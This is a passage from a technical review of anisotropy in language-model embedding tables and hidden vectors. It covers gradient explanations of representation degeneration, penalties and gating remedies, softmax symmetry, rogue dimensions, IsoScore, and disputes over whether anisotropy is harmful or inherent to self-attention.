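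T5-small's rows would have started at a length of about 22.6, but Luisto measured 522. Assuming starting lengths of √d, the rows grew an estimated 23-fold during training in T5-small, 19-fold in T5-base and 14-fold in T5-large. GPT-2's rows grew about sevenfold if their entries started with a standard deviation of 0.02. T5-small's rows are about 130 times as long as GPT-2's, and most of that gap was there before training, since the starting values contribute a factor of about 41 and extra growth a factor of about 3.

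Nothing in the code prevents the growth. Each T5 sublayer first rescales its input vectors to a standard size, so longer rows do not produce larger numbers inside it. The learned weights in the final normalization can then shrink the final vector to compensate.

The optimizer, the rule that turns training signals into changes to the weights, may have driven the growth. *Adafactor* (2018) describes an optimizer that can set its step size by multiplying a chosen rate by the root-mean-square size of the matrix it is updating. Under this rule, a table with entries around 1 takes steps 50 times as large as a table with entries around 0.02, and the steps grow as the table grows. If Google trained T5 this way, the long starting rows and the later growth would both come from starting the table at a standard deviation of 1. The model code does not record which optimizer produced the published weights,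 so this part of the explanation is a conjecture.

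## How the prediction loss can push token vectors together

A language model's prediction loss pushes vectors away from wrong answers, as negative samples do in skip-gram. At each position in the text, every token except the actual next one counts as a wrong answer. Several papers since 2019 explain the shared direction by working out how this loss moves each row of the unembedding table.

### The gradient of one row

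Write h for the model's final vector at one position in the text and wᵢ for row i of the unembedding table. The score of token i is sᵢ = wᵢ·h, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

If the actual next token is t, the loss at this position is −log pₜ, which equals −sₜ + log Σⱼ exp(sⱼ). Raising the score of a wrong token i increases the loss at the rate pᵢ. Raising the score of the right token changes the loss at the rate pₜ − 1, which is negative. Each score changes with its row at the rate h, so

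gradient for row i = (pᵢ − yᵢ) h,

where yᵢ is 1 for the right token and 0 for all others. Gradient descent moves each row a small step against its gradient. The right token's row moves along h in proportion to 1 − pₜ, and every other row moves the opposite way in proportion to its own probability.

Suppose a vocabulary has four tokens with probabilities 0.6, 0.3, 0.09 and 0.01, and the first is the correct next token. With a step size of 1, their four rows move by +0.4h, −0.3h, −0.09h and −0.01h. All four movements lie along one line, and they add up to zero.

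A token's row moves towards the final vectors at positions where the token is the right answer, and away from all final vectors in proportion to the probability it receives there. At the start of training, every token in a vocabulary of N has a probability of about 1/N. If a token makes up a fraction f of the text and h̄ is the average final vector, its row at first moves on average by roughly (f − 1/N)h̄ per position. In a vocabulary of 50,000, rows of tokens more frequent than 1 in 50,000 move towards h̄ and all other rows move away from it. Most rows move away, because a few common tokens make up most of any text. By this estimate, the row of a token that makes up 1% of the text moves about 500 times as far as that of a token that never occurs.

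### Tokens that are rarely the right answer

Gao, He and colleagues (2019), in *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models*, noticed the effect in an English-to-German translation model with weight tying. A two-dimensional projection of its embedding table showed the rows bunched in a narrow cone, and almost all cosines between them were positive. For comparison, they projected a word2vec table and the output rows of a small image classifier, and both were spread around the origin. They also say that Mu and Viswanath's observations on GloVe agree with this, which is doubtful because Mu and Viswanath measured a substantial mean vector in their GloVe table.

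Their explanation is that most tokens are rarely the correct prediction, so training pushes their rows away from nearly every final vector, in similar directions for all rare tokens. To make this precise, they first consider a token that never occurs in the training text. They hold all other weights fixed and treat the loss as a function of this token's row w. The loss is then the average over positions of log(exp(w·h) + G), where G is the sum of the exponentiated scores of the other tokens.

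Gao and colleagues call v a uniformly negative direction if v·h is below zero at every position. Their first theorem is that if such a direction exists, the best w for an unseen token is infinitely long. Moving w further along v lowers the token's probability at every position, so the loss keeps falling towards a bound it reaches at no finite length. These directions form a convex cone, which is the same for every unseen token.

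By the second theorem, such a direction exists if and only if the convex hull of the final vectors (the set of all their weighted averages) does not contain the origin. If some weighted average of the final vectors is zero, its dot product with v is also zero. But if v had a negative dot product with every final vector, its dot product with that average would be negative, so no such v can exist. Conversely, if the hull does not contain the origin, some plane through the origin has the whole hull strictly on one side, and the direction perpendicular to that plane, pointing away from the hull, is uniformly negative.

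Gao and colleagues argue that layer normalization, which many models apply just before the final scores, almost guarantees this condition. It subtracts the average of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each entry j by a learned number gⱼ and adds a learned number bⱼ. The entries sum to zero after the subtraction, so every final vector satisfies

Σⱼ hⱼ/gⱼ = Σⱼ bⱼ/gⱼ.

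All final vectors therefore lie in one plane, which doesn't pass through the origin unless the right-hand side is zero. When the right-hand side is nonzero, the vector with entries 1/gⱼ, or its negative, is a uniformly negative direction.

The proof does not show how far the plane is from the origin. If the plane is very close, a row must move far to lower its scores noticeably. The proof also does not cover RMSNorm, the normalization in Llama models, which rescales the vector without subtracting an average or adding bⱼ. The condition may still hold without layer normalization. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Representation Degeneration Problem in Language Modeling*, found that the dot product of two final vectors in their recurrent models was almost always positive. If all these dot products are positive, the negative of the sum of all final vectors is a uniformly negative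 direction.

The length would grow toward infinity only slowly, because the push on a wrong token is proportional to its probability and fades as the probability falls. If h were the same at every position, plain gradient descent would lower an unseen token's score by only an estimated 2.3 for each tenfold increase in training steps.

A third theorem extends the argument to tokens that occur in a small fraction ε of sentences. The loss is then 1 − ε times the loss on sentences without the token plus ε times the loss on sentences with it. The theorem assumes that the first loss is α-strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards at a rate of at least α in every direction. It also assumes that the second loss stays between −B and B and never curves downwards faster than β. If ε < α/(α + β), adding the second loss moves the best row by a squared distance of at most

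4εB / (α − ε(α + β)).

Two rare tokens are absent from nearly the same sentences, so the best rows for both should be close together.

The second theorem assumes a strongly convex loss, which has its minimum at a finite point. The first theorem puts the minimum for an unseen token at infinity, so the two theorems cannot describe the same loss. Weight decay would fix this, because a penalty on squared length adds upward curvature in every direction. But α would then be about as small as the decay rate, and the bound would apply only to extremely rare tokens.

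### Penalizing the average cosine

Gao and colleagues then added a penalty to the loss. They summed the cosines between all pairs of different rows, divided the sum by N² and multiplied it by a strength γ, which they set to 1. With γ = 1, the penalty is (N − 1)/N times the raw pairwise cosine, so computing it takes only one pass over the rows.

With the penalty, the projected rows spread around the origin and the singular values became more even. Translation quality also improved on BLEU, a score out of 100 for overlap with reference translations. The English to German score rose from 27.30 to 28.38 for the base model and from 28.40 to 28.94 for a larger one, and the German to English score rose from 31.00 to 31.93.

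They also tested the penalty on AWD-LSTM, a recurrent language model, using WikiText-2, a small set of Wikipedia articles. Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, fell by up to 2.0 points. Zhang and colleagues repeated the test on Penn Treebank, another small benchmark, with AWD-LSTM and a variant called MoS, and found much smaller gains.

| Test | Test perplexity without penalty | With penalty |
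|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, WikiText-2, AWD-LSTM | 66.0 | 65.2 |
| The same, fine-tuned | 65.8 | 64.1 |
| The same, with a cache of recent words | 52.0 | 50.0 |
| Zhang and colleagues, Penn Treebank, AWD-LSTM | 59.14 | 58.94 |
| The same, fine-tuned | 57.27 | 57.18 |
| Zhang and colleagues, Penn Treebank, MoS | 56.18 | 56.18 |
| The same, fine-tuned | 54.64 | 54.73 |

Zhang and colleagues lowered the test perplexity of the MoS baseline from 56.18 to 54.94 just by switching to a newer version of PyTorch. The penalty's effects on Penn Treebank were all much smaller. The two sets of results come from different datasets, so they do not directly contradict each other, but they give little reason to expect the penalty to improve language modelling in general.

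Zhang and colleagues also object that the penalty may not remove the cone. The penalty pushes a rare token's row away from the average direction of the other rows. If the other rows mostly point towards the final vectors, the loss already pushes the rare row in the same direction as the penalty. They prove that the best row for an unseen token can still be infinitely long in this case.

A second theorem gives a more general condition, which many rare words reportedly meet in practice. With γ = 1, the condition requires a token's average probability to be above about 4/N. Because probabilities sum to 1 at every position, the theorem can, by a rough estimate, cover fewer than a quarter of all tokens at once, and most of those are probably common.

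As an alternative, Zhang and colleagues penalize the squared distance between two rows in proportion to how similar their final vectors are. This penalty keeps an unseen token's row finite. On Penn Treebank, it lowered the fine-tuned test perplexity from 57.27 to 56.44 for AWD-LSTM and from 54.64 to 54.38 for MoS.

### Freezing and gating the rare rows

If rare tokens start the process, leaving their rows untrained should reduce it. Yu, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens*, tested this with a six-layer transformer on WikiText-103, a collection of about 103 million words. They divided the vocabulary by frequency into frequent (30%), medium (50%) and rare (20%) groups. In ordinary training, the rare rows separated from the rest first, and the other groups followed. They then trained the model again with the rare rows frozen at their random starting values.

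Evenness of spread was measured with Mu and Viswanath's ratio, computed over the table's principal directions. The ratio is 1 for a perfectly even table.

| Token group | Perplexity, all rows trained | Perplexity, rare rows frozen | Evenness, all rows trained | Evenness, rare rows frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 16.58 | 16.48 | 0.426 | 0.840 |
| Medium | 224.24 | 233.92 | 0.286 | 0.651 |
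| Rare | 813.76 | 3,017.53 | 0.198 | 0.831 |
| All | 20.77 | 20.78 | 0.293 | 0.739 |

The rare group's 0.831 is weak evidence, because frozen rows keep the score of a random table and short rows raise this ratio whatever their directions. The change in the frequent group is better evidence, because those rows did train and their evenness nearly doubled.

Yu and colleagues next split the gradient of a rare row into three parts. Part (a) pulls the row towards final vectors for which its token is the right answer. Part (b) pushes it away from final vectors whose right answer is a token outside the rare group, and part (c) from those whose right answer is another rare token. Switching off (c) alone raised the overall evenness only slightly, from 0.293 to 0.317. Perplexity on rare tokens was almost ten times as high with (b) active as with (b) switched off. They concluded that the main cause is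 (b), the push that Gao and colleagues had described.

Their remedy, adaptive gradient gating, weakens part (b) instead of removing it. It counts how often each token occurred over the last K training steps, where K is the number of steps in one pass through the data. It treats a token as rare if its count divided by K is below a threshold, and they tried thresholds from 0.01 to 0.05. For rare tokens, it multiplies part (b) by this quotient, so the rarest tokens get the smallest push. A second gate limits part (c) for tokens rarer than the average rare token.

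Two 24-layer models with the architecture of GPT-2 medium were trained from scratch, one with gating and one without. Overall perplexity was 15.51 for both, but gating raised evenness from 0.377 to 0.813 and lowered perplexity on rare tokens from 438.67 to 75.39. The model with gating predicted 345 distinct rare tokens, compared with 91 without gating and 300 in the human text. Gating also raised the correlation between row cosines and human similarity ratings on all four test sets, for example from 33.57 to 55.13 on MEN. Evenness was 0.367 without the first gate, no better than in ordinary training, and 0.701 without the second.

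The unchanged overall perplexity is compatible with a large gain on rare tokens because those tokens hardly ever occur. Yu and colleagues compared their translation results with published scores. For the base model, gating reached 28.70 BLEU and the cosine penalty reached 28.38.

### Why the loss does not fix the mean

Biś, Podkorytov and Liu (2021) give a broader account in *Too Much in Common*. At each position, every row but one moves in the direction −h, which they call the "common enemy effect". Repeated over the training text, this would move the whole table away from the origin. According to Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, Biś and colleagues traced anisotropy to this shift of the mean vector and found that the rows were almost perfectly isotropic when measured from the mean.

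Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk call the explanation incomplete because it accounts for how many rows move in each direction but not how far they move. The rows for the wrong tokens together move by −(1 − pₜ)h and the row for the right token moves by +(1 − pₜ)h, so the movements always sum to zero. Under plain gradient descent, the mean vector of the table therefore does not change.

This follows from a general property of the softmax. Add the same vector c to every row of the unembedding table. The score of token i changes from wᵢ·h to wᵢ·h + c·h. The added amount c·h varies from position to position, but at any one position it is the same for all tokens. The new probability is

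exp(sᵢ + c·h) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ + c·h) = exp(c·h) exp(sᵢ) / [exp(c·h) Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)] = pᵢ.

The factor exp(c·h) cancels, so the probabilities and the loss stay the same on any text. If a model's unembedding table is untied, its loss therefore depends only on the differences between the table's rows, not on their mean.

Adding the same vector to every row of an untied unembedding table can change both measures of anisotropy without changing the model's predictions. For example, if the rows are random and have length 1, adding the same vector of length 3 to each raises the average cosine from 0 to about 0.9 and the relative mean norm from about 0 to 0.95. So for an untied unembedding table, neither measure by itself can show that a model has lost any ability to tell tokens apart at its output.

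The loss does determine the position of rare tokens' rows relative to those of common tokens. A model that had learned only token frequencies would have to score a token that appears 1 time in 100 higher than one that appears 1 time in 10 million by ln(100,000), or about 11.5. Without separate bias terms, this gap must come from differences between the rows along the direction of the average final vector. The pushes in Gao and colleagues' argument help create the gap, but they do not determine where the origin lies within it.

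Initialization, weight decay and the optimizer determine the mean vector. A GPT-style table of 50,257 rows and 768 columns, with random entries of standard deviation 0.02, starts with a mean vector about 0.0025 long (an estimate), and plain gradient descent does not change it. *Neural Mechanics* (Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2020) treats the softmax symmetry as one of several that conserve some quantity during training. Here the conserved quantity is the sum of the rows. The symmetry holds for every batch of data, so random sampling does not change the sum. Weight decay shrinks it exponentially, at a rate that does not depend on the data.

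Kunin and colleagues checked this on VGG-16, an image classifier trained with stochastic gradient descent, and the sums over its final layer matched the predicted curves almost perfectly. With their learning rate of 0.1 and weight decay of 0.005, the estimated time for the sum to halve is about 1,400 steps. They did not test a language model, but the derivation relies only on the softmax and the update rule.

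Adam, the optimizer used for most language models, divides each row's step by a running measure of that row's past gradients. This stops the steps from cancelling, which Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk identify as the way the mean moves. Gao and colleagues used Adam to train the translation model with the narrow cone, whereas they trained their recurrent language models with a variant of plain gradient descent, under which the output gradients could not have moved the mean. Gating also breaks the cancellation, so the mean can move even under plain gradient descent. It weakens the push on rare rows without weakening the matching pull on the correct token's row.

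The average cosine can be positive even if the mean vector stays fixed. Suppose 90% of the rows are rare tokens with a component of −0.1 along the average final vector, and 10% are common tokens with a component of +0.9. Each row also has a random part of length 0.2. The mean vector is zero, but the average cosine is about 0.09, because the many short rare rows point roughly the same way. So without Adam, the loss can produce some pairwise similarity but not a long mean vector.

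### What follows for each kind of table

An untied unembedding table receives exactly the gradients described above. By this argument, the rows for rare tokens should gather on the side facing away from the average final vector, and the rows for common tokens on the other side. The argument doesn't determine the length of the mean vector, which should stay near zero under plain gradient descent, with or without weight decay, but may grow under Adam.

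An untied embedding table receives none of these gradients directly. Its gradients pass back through all the layers and reach only the rows of tokens in the input, so the rows of absent tokens get no common push. Adding a constant vector to every row also changes the input to the first layer, so it is not a symmetry. Gao and colleagues' argument therefore gives no reason to expect a shared direction in this table. A shared direction there would need another explanation, and its absence would not be evidence against their argument. In an untied OLMo-1B model, Lopardo and colleagues found that the embedding table stayed much closer to its starting values than the unembedding table did.

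A tied table receives both output gradients and input gradients, which come from the layers above. A token that never occurs gets only output gradients, so Gao and colleagues' first theorem applies to it unchanged. The loss now depends on the mean, because adding the same vector to every row leaves the output step unaffected but changes what the first layer receives. The input gradients need not sum to zero, so they can move the mean even under plain gradient descent. As long as the output gradients are stronger than the input gradients, the rows for rare tokens should share a direction, much as they do in an untied unembedding table. In a tied OLMo-1B model, Lopardo and colleagues found that output gradients made up about 70% of the total gradient norm over the first 1,000 steps.

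## Disputes over whether anisotropy is real, harmful or inevitable

By 2021 researchers broadly agreed that the vectors inside BERT and GPT-2 have high average cosine similarity, but they began to disagree about what this means. Some argued that the average cosine is misleading, and others that a shared direction is harmless. Researchers later disagreed about whether transformers, the attention-based networks behind nearly all current language models, can avoid a shared direction.

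### Rogue dimensions

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, looked for the entries of the vectors that produce a high average cosine. The cosine of two vectors x and y is a sum with one term per dimension:

contribution of dimension i = xᵢyᵢ / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

Averaging this term over many random pairs gives the dimension's contribution to the average cosine, and the contributions of all dimensions sum to that average. If 768 dimensions contributed equally, each would contribute 0.13% of it.

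The data come from 85,000 tokens of English Wikipedia run through BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet, all with 12 layers and 768 dimensions, with 500,000 random pairs of vectors drawn from each layer. Word2vec and GloVe embeddings with 300 dimensions are included for comparison. The last column is the sum of the three largest shares.

| Vectors | Average cosine | Share of the largest dimension | Share of the largest three |
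|---|---|---|---|
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76.3% | 97.2% |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66.3% | 94.5% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88.4% | 88.9% |
| GPT-2, layer 0 | 0.484 | 5.4% | 15.6% |
| RoBERTa, layer 0 | 0.143 | 72.6% | 78.7% |
| BERT, layer 0 | 0.066 | 15.9% | 27.0% |
| XLNet, layer 0 | 0.037 | 30.0% | 37.1% |
| word2vec | 0.130 | 3.1% | 7.7% |
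| GloVe | 0.104 | 10.5% | 29.6% |

Timkey and van Schijndel call the dominant dimensions "rogue". In XLNet's last layer, dimension 667 has an average value of 180, while the other entries average about −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77. The rogue dimensions have strong activations at full stops and at the first position in a text. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, the average cosine similarity between tokens in first position is above 0.99, compared with 0.62 in GPT-2 and 0.56 in RoBERTa for tokens elsewhere.

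A large but constant entry would raise every cosine by a similar amount and leave the ranking of pairs unchanged. To test for this, they deleted the top dimension and measured how much of the variation in the original cosines the remaining 767 explained. It was 4.6% in BERT's layer 11 and 2.8% in XLNet's last layer, so a single dimension largely determined which pairs looked alike. In layer 0, the remaining dimensions explained 99.9% of the variation for GPT-2, BERT and XLNet, and 81% for RoBERTa.

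The dimensions that dominate cosine similarity matter much less for prediction. Setting them to zero in the last layer of GPT-2 or XLNet barely changed next-token probabilities. The mismatch between their effects on similarity and on prediction was smaller in BERT.

They conclude that anisotropy is an artefact of a few outlier dimensions and not a property of the whole space. The evidence supports only the narrower claim that the vectors share a direction with large entries in a few coordinates. The average cosine is almost exactly ‖u‖², where u is the average of the vectors scaled to length 1, and dimension i contributes almost exactly uᵢ², so a rogue dimension is a coordinate in which u has a large entry. Rotating all the vectors together would spread that entry over many coordinates without changing any cosine. GPT-2's layer 0 has an average cosine of 0.484 and no dominant coordinate,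 yet its shared direction is as real as XLNet's. The deletion test is the stronger part of their case, because it shows that in some upper layers cosines between tokens carry information about only one to five dimensions.

Layer 0 is the closest of these layers to the embedding table but, as in Ethayarajh's study, is not the same as the table. Luisto's average cosine over the rows of GPT-2's table is 0.27, compared with 0.484 at layer 0. For RoBERTa-base, the figures are 0.023 and 0.143. The same method works unchanged on an embedding table, since squaring the entries of u shows whether the table's shared direction lies along a few coordinates.

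### Spread around the mean

Rudman, Gillman and colleagues (2021), in *IsoScore*, object to the average cosine on different grounds. In statistics, a distribution is isotropic if it varies equally in every direction around its mean, wherever that mean is. The average cosine depends heavily on the position of the mean, so they argue that it does not measure isotropy at all. Their replacement works in four steps:

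1. Rotate the vectors onto their principal components and record the variance λᵢ along each of the n components.
2. Rescale the list of variances so that its length is √n, the length of a list of n ones.
3. Measure its distance from the list of ones and divide by the largest possible distance, √(2(n − √n)). The result is the defect δ.
4. Compute the score ((n − δ²(n − √n))² − n) / (n(n − 1)).

The steps collapse into something much simpler. The squared distance in step 3 is 2(n − S), where S = √n · Σλᵢ / √(Σλᵢ²). Then n − δ²(n − √n) is just S, and the score becomes

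IsoScore = (k − 1) / (n − 1), where k = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ².

k roughly counts the dimensions in use. It equals n when all variances are equal and 1 when only one is nonzero. For points in a plane with variances 1 and 75, the formula gives k = 1.03, matching the value Rudman and colleagues found from sampled points. The average cosine similarity between those points is close to 0, the value for a perfectly even spread.

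An invented table shows how far apart the average cosine and the IsoScore can be. Suppose it has 10,000 rows in 100 dimensions, each with a component of 3 along one axis and a random remainder of length 1. The average cosine is 0.9, and the IsoScore is about 1 because the rows vary equally in all directions around their mean. If the shared component changes sign in half the rows, rows on the same side still have cosines of about 0.9, rows on opposite sides have cosines of about −0.9, and the average is 0. The mean vector also shrinks to almost nothing, so the table would look perfectly even by both average cosine and relative mean norm. But the variance is now 9.01 along one axis and 0.01 along each of the other 99, so k is 1.23 and the IsoScore is 0.002.

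IsoScore has the opposite weakness, since it gives a perfect score to the original table, in which every pair of rows has a cosine near 0.9. Which weakness matters depends on how the embeddings are used. A long mean vector harms nearest-neighbour search by raw cosine, but shifting every row of an untied unembedding table by the same vector changes the mean without changing any prediction.

Rudman and colleagues applied the score to GPT, GPT-2, BERT and DistilBERT on a Wikipedia corpus. Every layer of every model scored below 0.18, with no significant decline between the earlier and later layers. They also found lower average cosines than previous studies, and they attribute the difference to sampling noise because some of those studies used as few as 1,000 pairs. Noise is unlikely to explain a large gap, because cosines lie between −1 and 1, so the average of 1,000 independent pairs has a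 standard error of at most about 0.03.

All of these measurements are of contextual representations, but IsoScore works equally well on an embedding table if it is computed from enough rows. A random table with N rows and d columns scores roughly 1/(1 + d/N), so one the size of Llama 3.2 1B's embedding table would score about 0.98, while a sample of 1,000 of its rows would score only about 0.33.

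### Whether removing the shared direction helps

The evidence that anisotropy is harmful comes mostly from similarity tests like those of Mu and Viswanath, who always combined centring with removing strong directions. Timkey and van Schijndel tested centring separately. They averaged each word's contextual vectors over 200 to 500 sentences and compared the cosines with human ratings on four sets of word pairs. Subtracting the mean substantially improved agreement with the ratings in most models, but not in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the rogue dimensions also have very high variance. Also dividing each dimension by its standard deviation improved agreement most consistently, and the upper layers then matched the ratings about as well as the middle ones.

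*Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) lists further studies in which more evenly distributed sentence vectors improved similarity scores and document retrieval. These tasks use cosine similarity to rank pairs, and a large common component or a few dominant dimensions can distort the ranking.

Ait-Saada and Nadif (2023) studied grouping texts by topic in *Is Anisotropy Truly Harmful?* They found that strongly anisotropic vectors gave high-quality clusters, according to Mickus and Attieh (2024) in *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers*. Mickus and Attieh list other mixed results. Some researchers advise against making transformer vectors more isotropic, and one study found that enforcing isotropy hurt models fine-tuned to compare sentences.

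Mickus and Attieh argue mathematically that no set of vectors can be isotropic and also have well-defined clusters. A classifier works best when vectors with the same label sit close together and those with different labels sit far apart. The silhouette score measures this by comparing each vector's average distance to its own group with its distance to the nearest other group. They argue that a high IsoScore instead requires all distances to be large, including those within a group.

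The general claim is false. The derivation writes the IsoScore as the cosine between the list of variances and a list of ones, then treats this cosine as proportional to the sum of the variances. This omits the division by the Euclidean length of the list of variances, which makes the score a measure of evenness. Four small clusters of equal size at the corners of a square are a counterexample, because the variance is equal in both directions, so the IsoScore is 1, and the silhouette score is also close to 1.

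Isotropy conflicts with tight clustering by label when there are few labels. If each of K label groups shrinks to a point, the vectors vary in at most K − 1 directions, so their IsoScore in n dimensions cannot exceed (K − 2)/(n − 1). With two labels, it is 0. In next-token prediction every vocabulary item is a label, so there are usually far more labels than dimensions and this limit does not apply.

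Their experiments fit this narrower rule. They took sentence vectors for two tasks (whether a review is positive, and whether one sentence follows from another) and word2vec rows for two more (parts of speech and broad classes of meaning). They then trained a linear classifier for 1,000 steps, adjusting the vectors directly. Silhouette scores rose and IsoScores fell in all four tasks, with correlations between −0.81 and −0.98. The word2vec results show that labels can reshape a table of static rows in this way, but the training fitted those rows to a handful of categories, an objective that a language model's embedding table never trains on. The results also provide little evidence about the mean vector, because neither score changes when all vectors shift together.

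### Penalizing similar directions in small models

In *Dispersion Loss Counteracts Embedding Condensation and Improves Generalization in Small Language Models*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested harm more directly by reducing the cosines during training and then measuring the models' abilities. They compared the vectors of all tokens in a text after each layer. In GPT-2 and Qwen3-0.6B the cosines rose steeply with depth, but they rose less in the much larger GPT-2 XL and Qwen3-32B. The study's main measure is the rank correlation between layer number and average cosine, which reflects how steadily the cosine rises, not how high it gets.

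To rule out other differences between models, they trained four GPT-2-like models that differed only in the width of the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. The wider models again showed a smaller rise.

They then added a penalty to the usual prediction loss:

log Σ exp(−θᵢⱼ / (πτ)), summed over all pairs i ≠ j,

where θᵢⱼ is the angle between the vectors of tokens i and j, and τ is a setting, fixed at 1 in the main runs. With τ = 1, a pair pointing the same way adds 1 to the sum, a pair at right angles adds 0.61 and an opposite pair adds 0.37. The penalty covers every layer and enters the total loss with a weight of 0.1.

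The table gives average scores on ten language tests. For the first four rows, Liu and colleagues continued training existing models on 200 million tokens of Wikipedia text. For the last row, they trained a model from scratch on 156 billion tokens of web text.

| Model | Before | Standard loss | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 34.35 | 34.95 | 35.61 |
| GPT-2 medium | 37.80 | 38.55 | 39.35 |
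| Qwen3-0.6B | 44.11 | 45.93 | 47.45 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 53.18 | 54.57 | 55.68 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, from scratch | – | 34.84 | 36.01 |

The gains over the standard loss are consistent but small, ranging from 0.66 to 1.52 points in the first four rows, each of which averages three runs. Several alternatives came close to the penalty. On GPT-2, periodically resetting the embedding table scored 35.36, not significantly below the penalty's 35.61, but on Qwen3-1.7B it did worse than the standard loss.

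The average overstates the from-scratch result. Four of the ten scores fell, and without the 7.4-point gain on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the average gain would be 0.48 points. Eight of the ten scores for each model are multiples of 0.5, which is consistent with tests of 200 questions. On a test of that size, a score of 30% has an estimated standard error of about 3 points, which is as large as most of the differences between the models.

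The results give modest support to the idea that very similar contextual vectors make small models perform worse. They do not show that a shared direction in the embedding table has the same effect, because the penalty acts on the tokens of one text at a time, in every layer, whereas the cosine penalty of Gao and colleagues acts on the rows of the table. A network could satisfy the new penalty without changing its table much.

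### Whether self-attention makes it inevitable

One explanation is that the prediction loss causes anisotropy through rare tokens. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) tested this in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* by measuring the average cosine similarity between hidden vectors in models that read characters or bytes, where rare tokens should matter little. Every model had a high average in at least one layer. The averages tended to be highest in ByT5, CANINE-c and MANTa, which also predict characters or bytes.

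They repeated the measurement on speech and images. In the speech models wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and Whisper, every layer had an average cosine of at least 0.2. Most of the image transformers had high average cosines in some layers, but ViT's were low throughout. MiT's vectors were spread almost evenly across directions, as were those of most convolutional image networks, which have no attention in their standard form. Rare subword tokens therefore cannot be the only cause of anisotropy, but the results for ViT and MiT fit poorly with calling it "inherent".

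They propose that self-attention, the step in which each position collects information from others, is the cause. A layer computes a query vector and a key vector for every position, takes the dot product of one position's query with each key, and turns these scores into weights with a softmax. Attention is sharp when a few positions get nearly all the weight.

Godey and colleagues fed random input vectors to a single untrained BERT layer, adding the same vector to all of them and increasing its length. The outputs had a slightly higher average cosine similarity than the inputs at every length. Attention became sharper as the added vector grew, though only slightly while the vector was short. They then followed the queries and keys through the training checkpoints of MultiBERT, a set of retrained BERT models. In almost all attention heads, the average query and key came to point in similar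 or opposite directions, and attention sharpened over the same period. They suggest that training favours sharp attention and that this moves the vectors away from the origin.

The alignment cannot do the sharpening by itself. Write each query as the average query q̄ plus a deviation a, and each key as the average key k̄ plus a deviation b. The score is then

q̄·k̄ + a·k̄ + q̄·b + a·b.

If a query is q̄ + a and a key is k̄ + b, where q̄ and k̄ are the means, then q̄·k̄ and a·k̄ are the same for every key that the query is compared with. The softmax cancels both terms, as it cancels a constant vector added to every row of an unembedding table. Alignment between q̄ and k̄ increases only q̄·k̄, which cancels. A long average query can still sharpen attention through q̄·b if the keys differ along its direction, but this favours the same keys at every query position. Godey and colleagues acknowledge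 that their evidence is correlational and that they have not proved sharp attention impossible without anisotropy.

In one test, they correlated the mean-vector norm with the average cosine across layers for each model. They found no significant correlation for GPT-2, HuBERT and several others, and took this as a sign that a drift of the mean does not always explain anisotropy. A simpler explanation is that the mean-vector norm also grows with the length of the vectors, which can change a great deal from layer to layer. The two measures can then vary independently even if the average cosine comes entirely from a shared direction. Using the relative mean norm would have removed the effect of length.

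Machina and Mercer (2024) reached the opposite conclusion about inevitability in *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers*. They found that the large models in EleutherAI's Pythia family have isotropic contextual representations. Across the public training checkpoints, the anisotropic models did not develop as earlier theories predicted, and the large models' final normalization layer learned to make the vectors more isotropic. These isotropic models refute the claim that all transformers are anisotropic, but transformers may still have a tendency toward anisotropy that training can reverse.

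Liu and colleagues found similar evidence in another model family, using checkpoints of the 7B Olmo 3 model from initialization to the end of pre-training. Cosine similarity rose most strongly with depth before training began. The rise then weakened and finally turned into a fall. Stacked attention layers thus seem to make vectors more similar even before training, and the effect of training on this similarity differs between models.

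Neither side of this dispute measured an embedding table, which comes before any attention layer. Godey and colleagues filled theirs with random numbers and added the shared vector by hand, so their experiment shows what a layer does with a shared direction that is already there. If sharp attention did favor such a direction, the input gradients could create one in the table during training, but this is a conjecture.

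### The 2026 checkpoint study

Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) propose a geometric cause of anisotropy in *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML. They assume that the vectors of similar tokens lie close to a smooth curved surface of few dimensions. Near any point, the vectors then vary much more along the surface (the tangent directions) than away from it (the normal directions). The gradient of a weight matrix is the product of an error signal and the matrix's input, so larger input variation brings larger updates. Training should therefore keep strengthening the tangent directions and neglect the normal ones.

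They tested this on ten models, including versions of EuroBERT, Pythia and SmolLM2. They used the main directions of variation in the activations of early checkpoints to approximate the tangent directions. They then compared the gradient's squared size along these directions with its squared size along the same number of other directions. At the input to the last layer of EuroBERT-610m, the ratio fell from 20.6 early in training to 1.6 late in training. The effect usually weakened with training, but in ModernCamemBERT, a French model, the ratio at the first layer's input rose from 225 to 419.

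A large ratio is weak evidence for the theory, because much of its size comes from how Bernas and colleagues build the gradient matrix. They sum the product of the error signal and the centred activation over tokens. Even if the error signals were random noise, the matrix would be largest along the directions in which the activations vary most, which are the directions they selected. Their other test, which removes the selected directions and checks whether the rest of the gradient is more even, has the same weakness. Both tests subtract the mean activation first, so neither measures a shared direction of the kind that raises the raw cosine.

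The same study does measure embedding tables, which is rare in this literature. For four Pythia models, two SmolLM2 models and two EuroBERT models, Bernas and colleagues averaged each token's row over the checkpoints after the early phase of training and computed the row's typical distance from that average. In Pythia and SmolLM2, frequent tokens stayed closer to their average position, with a correlation of about −0.5 between distance and the logarithm of frequency. In EuroBERT, the correlation was about −0.2 for the smaller model and +0.1 for the larger one.

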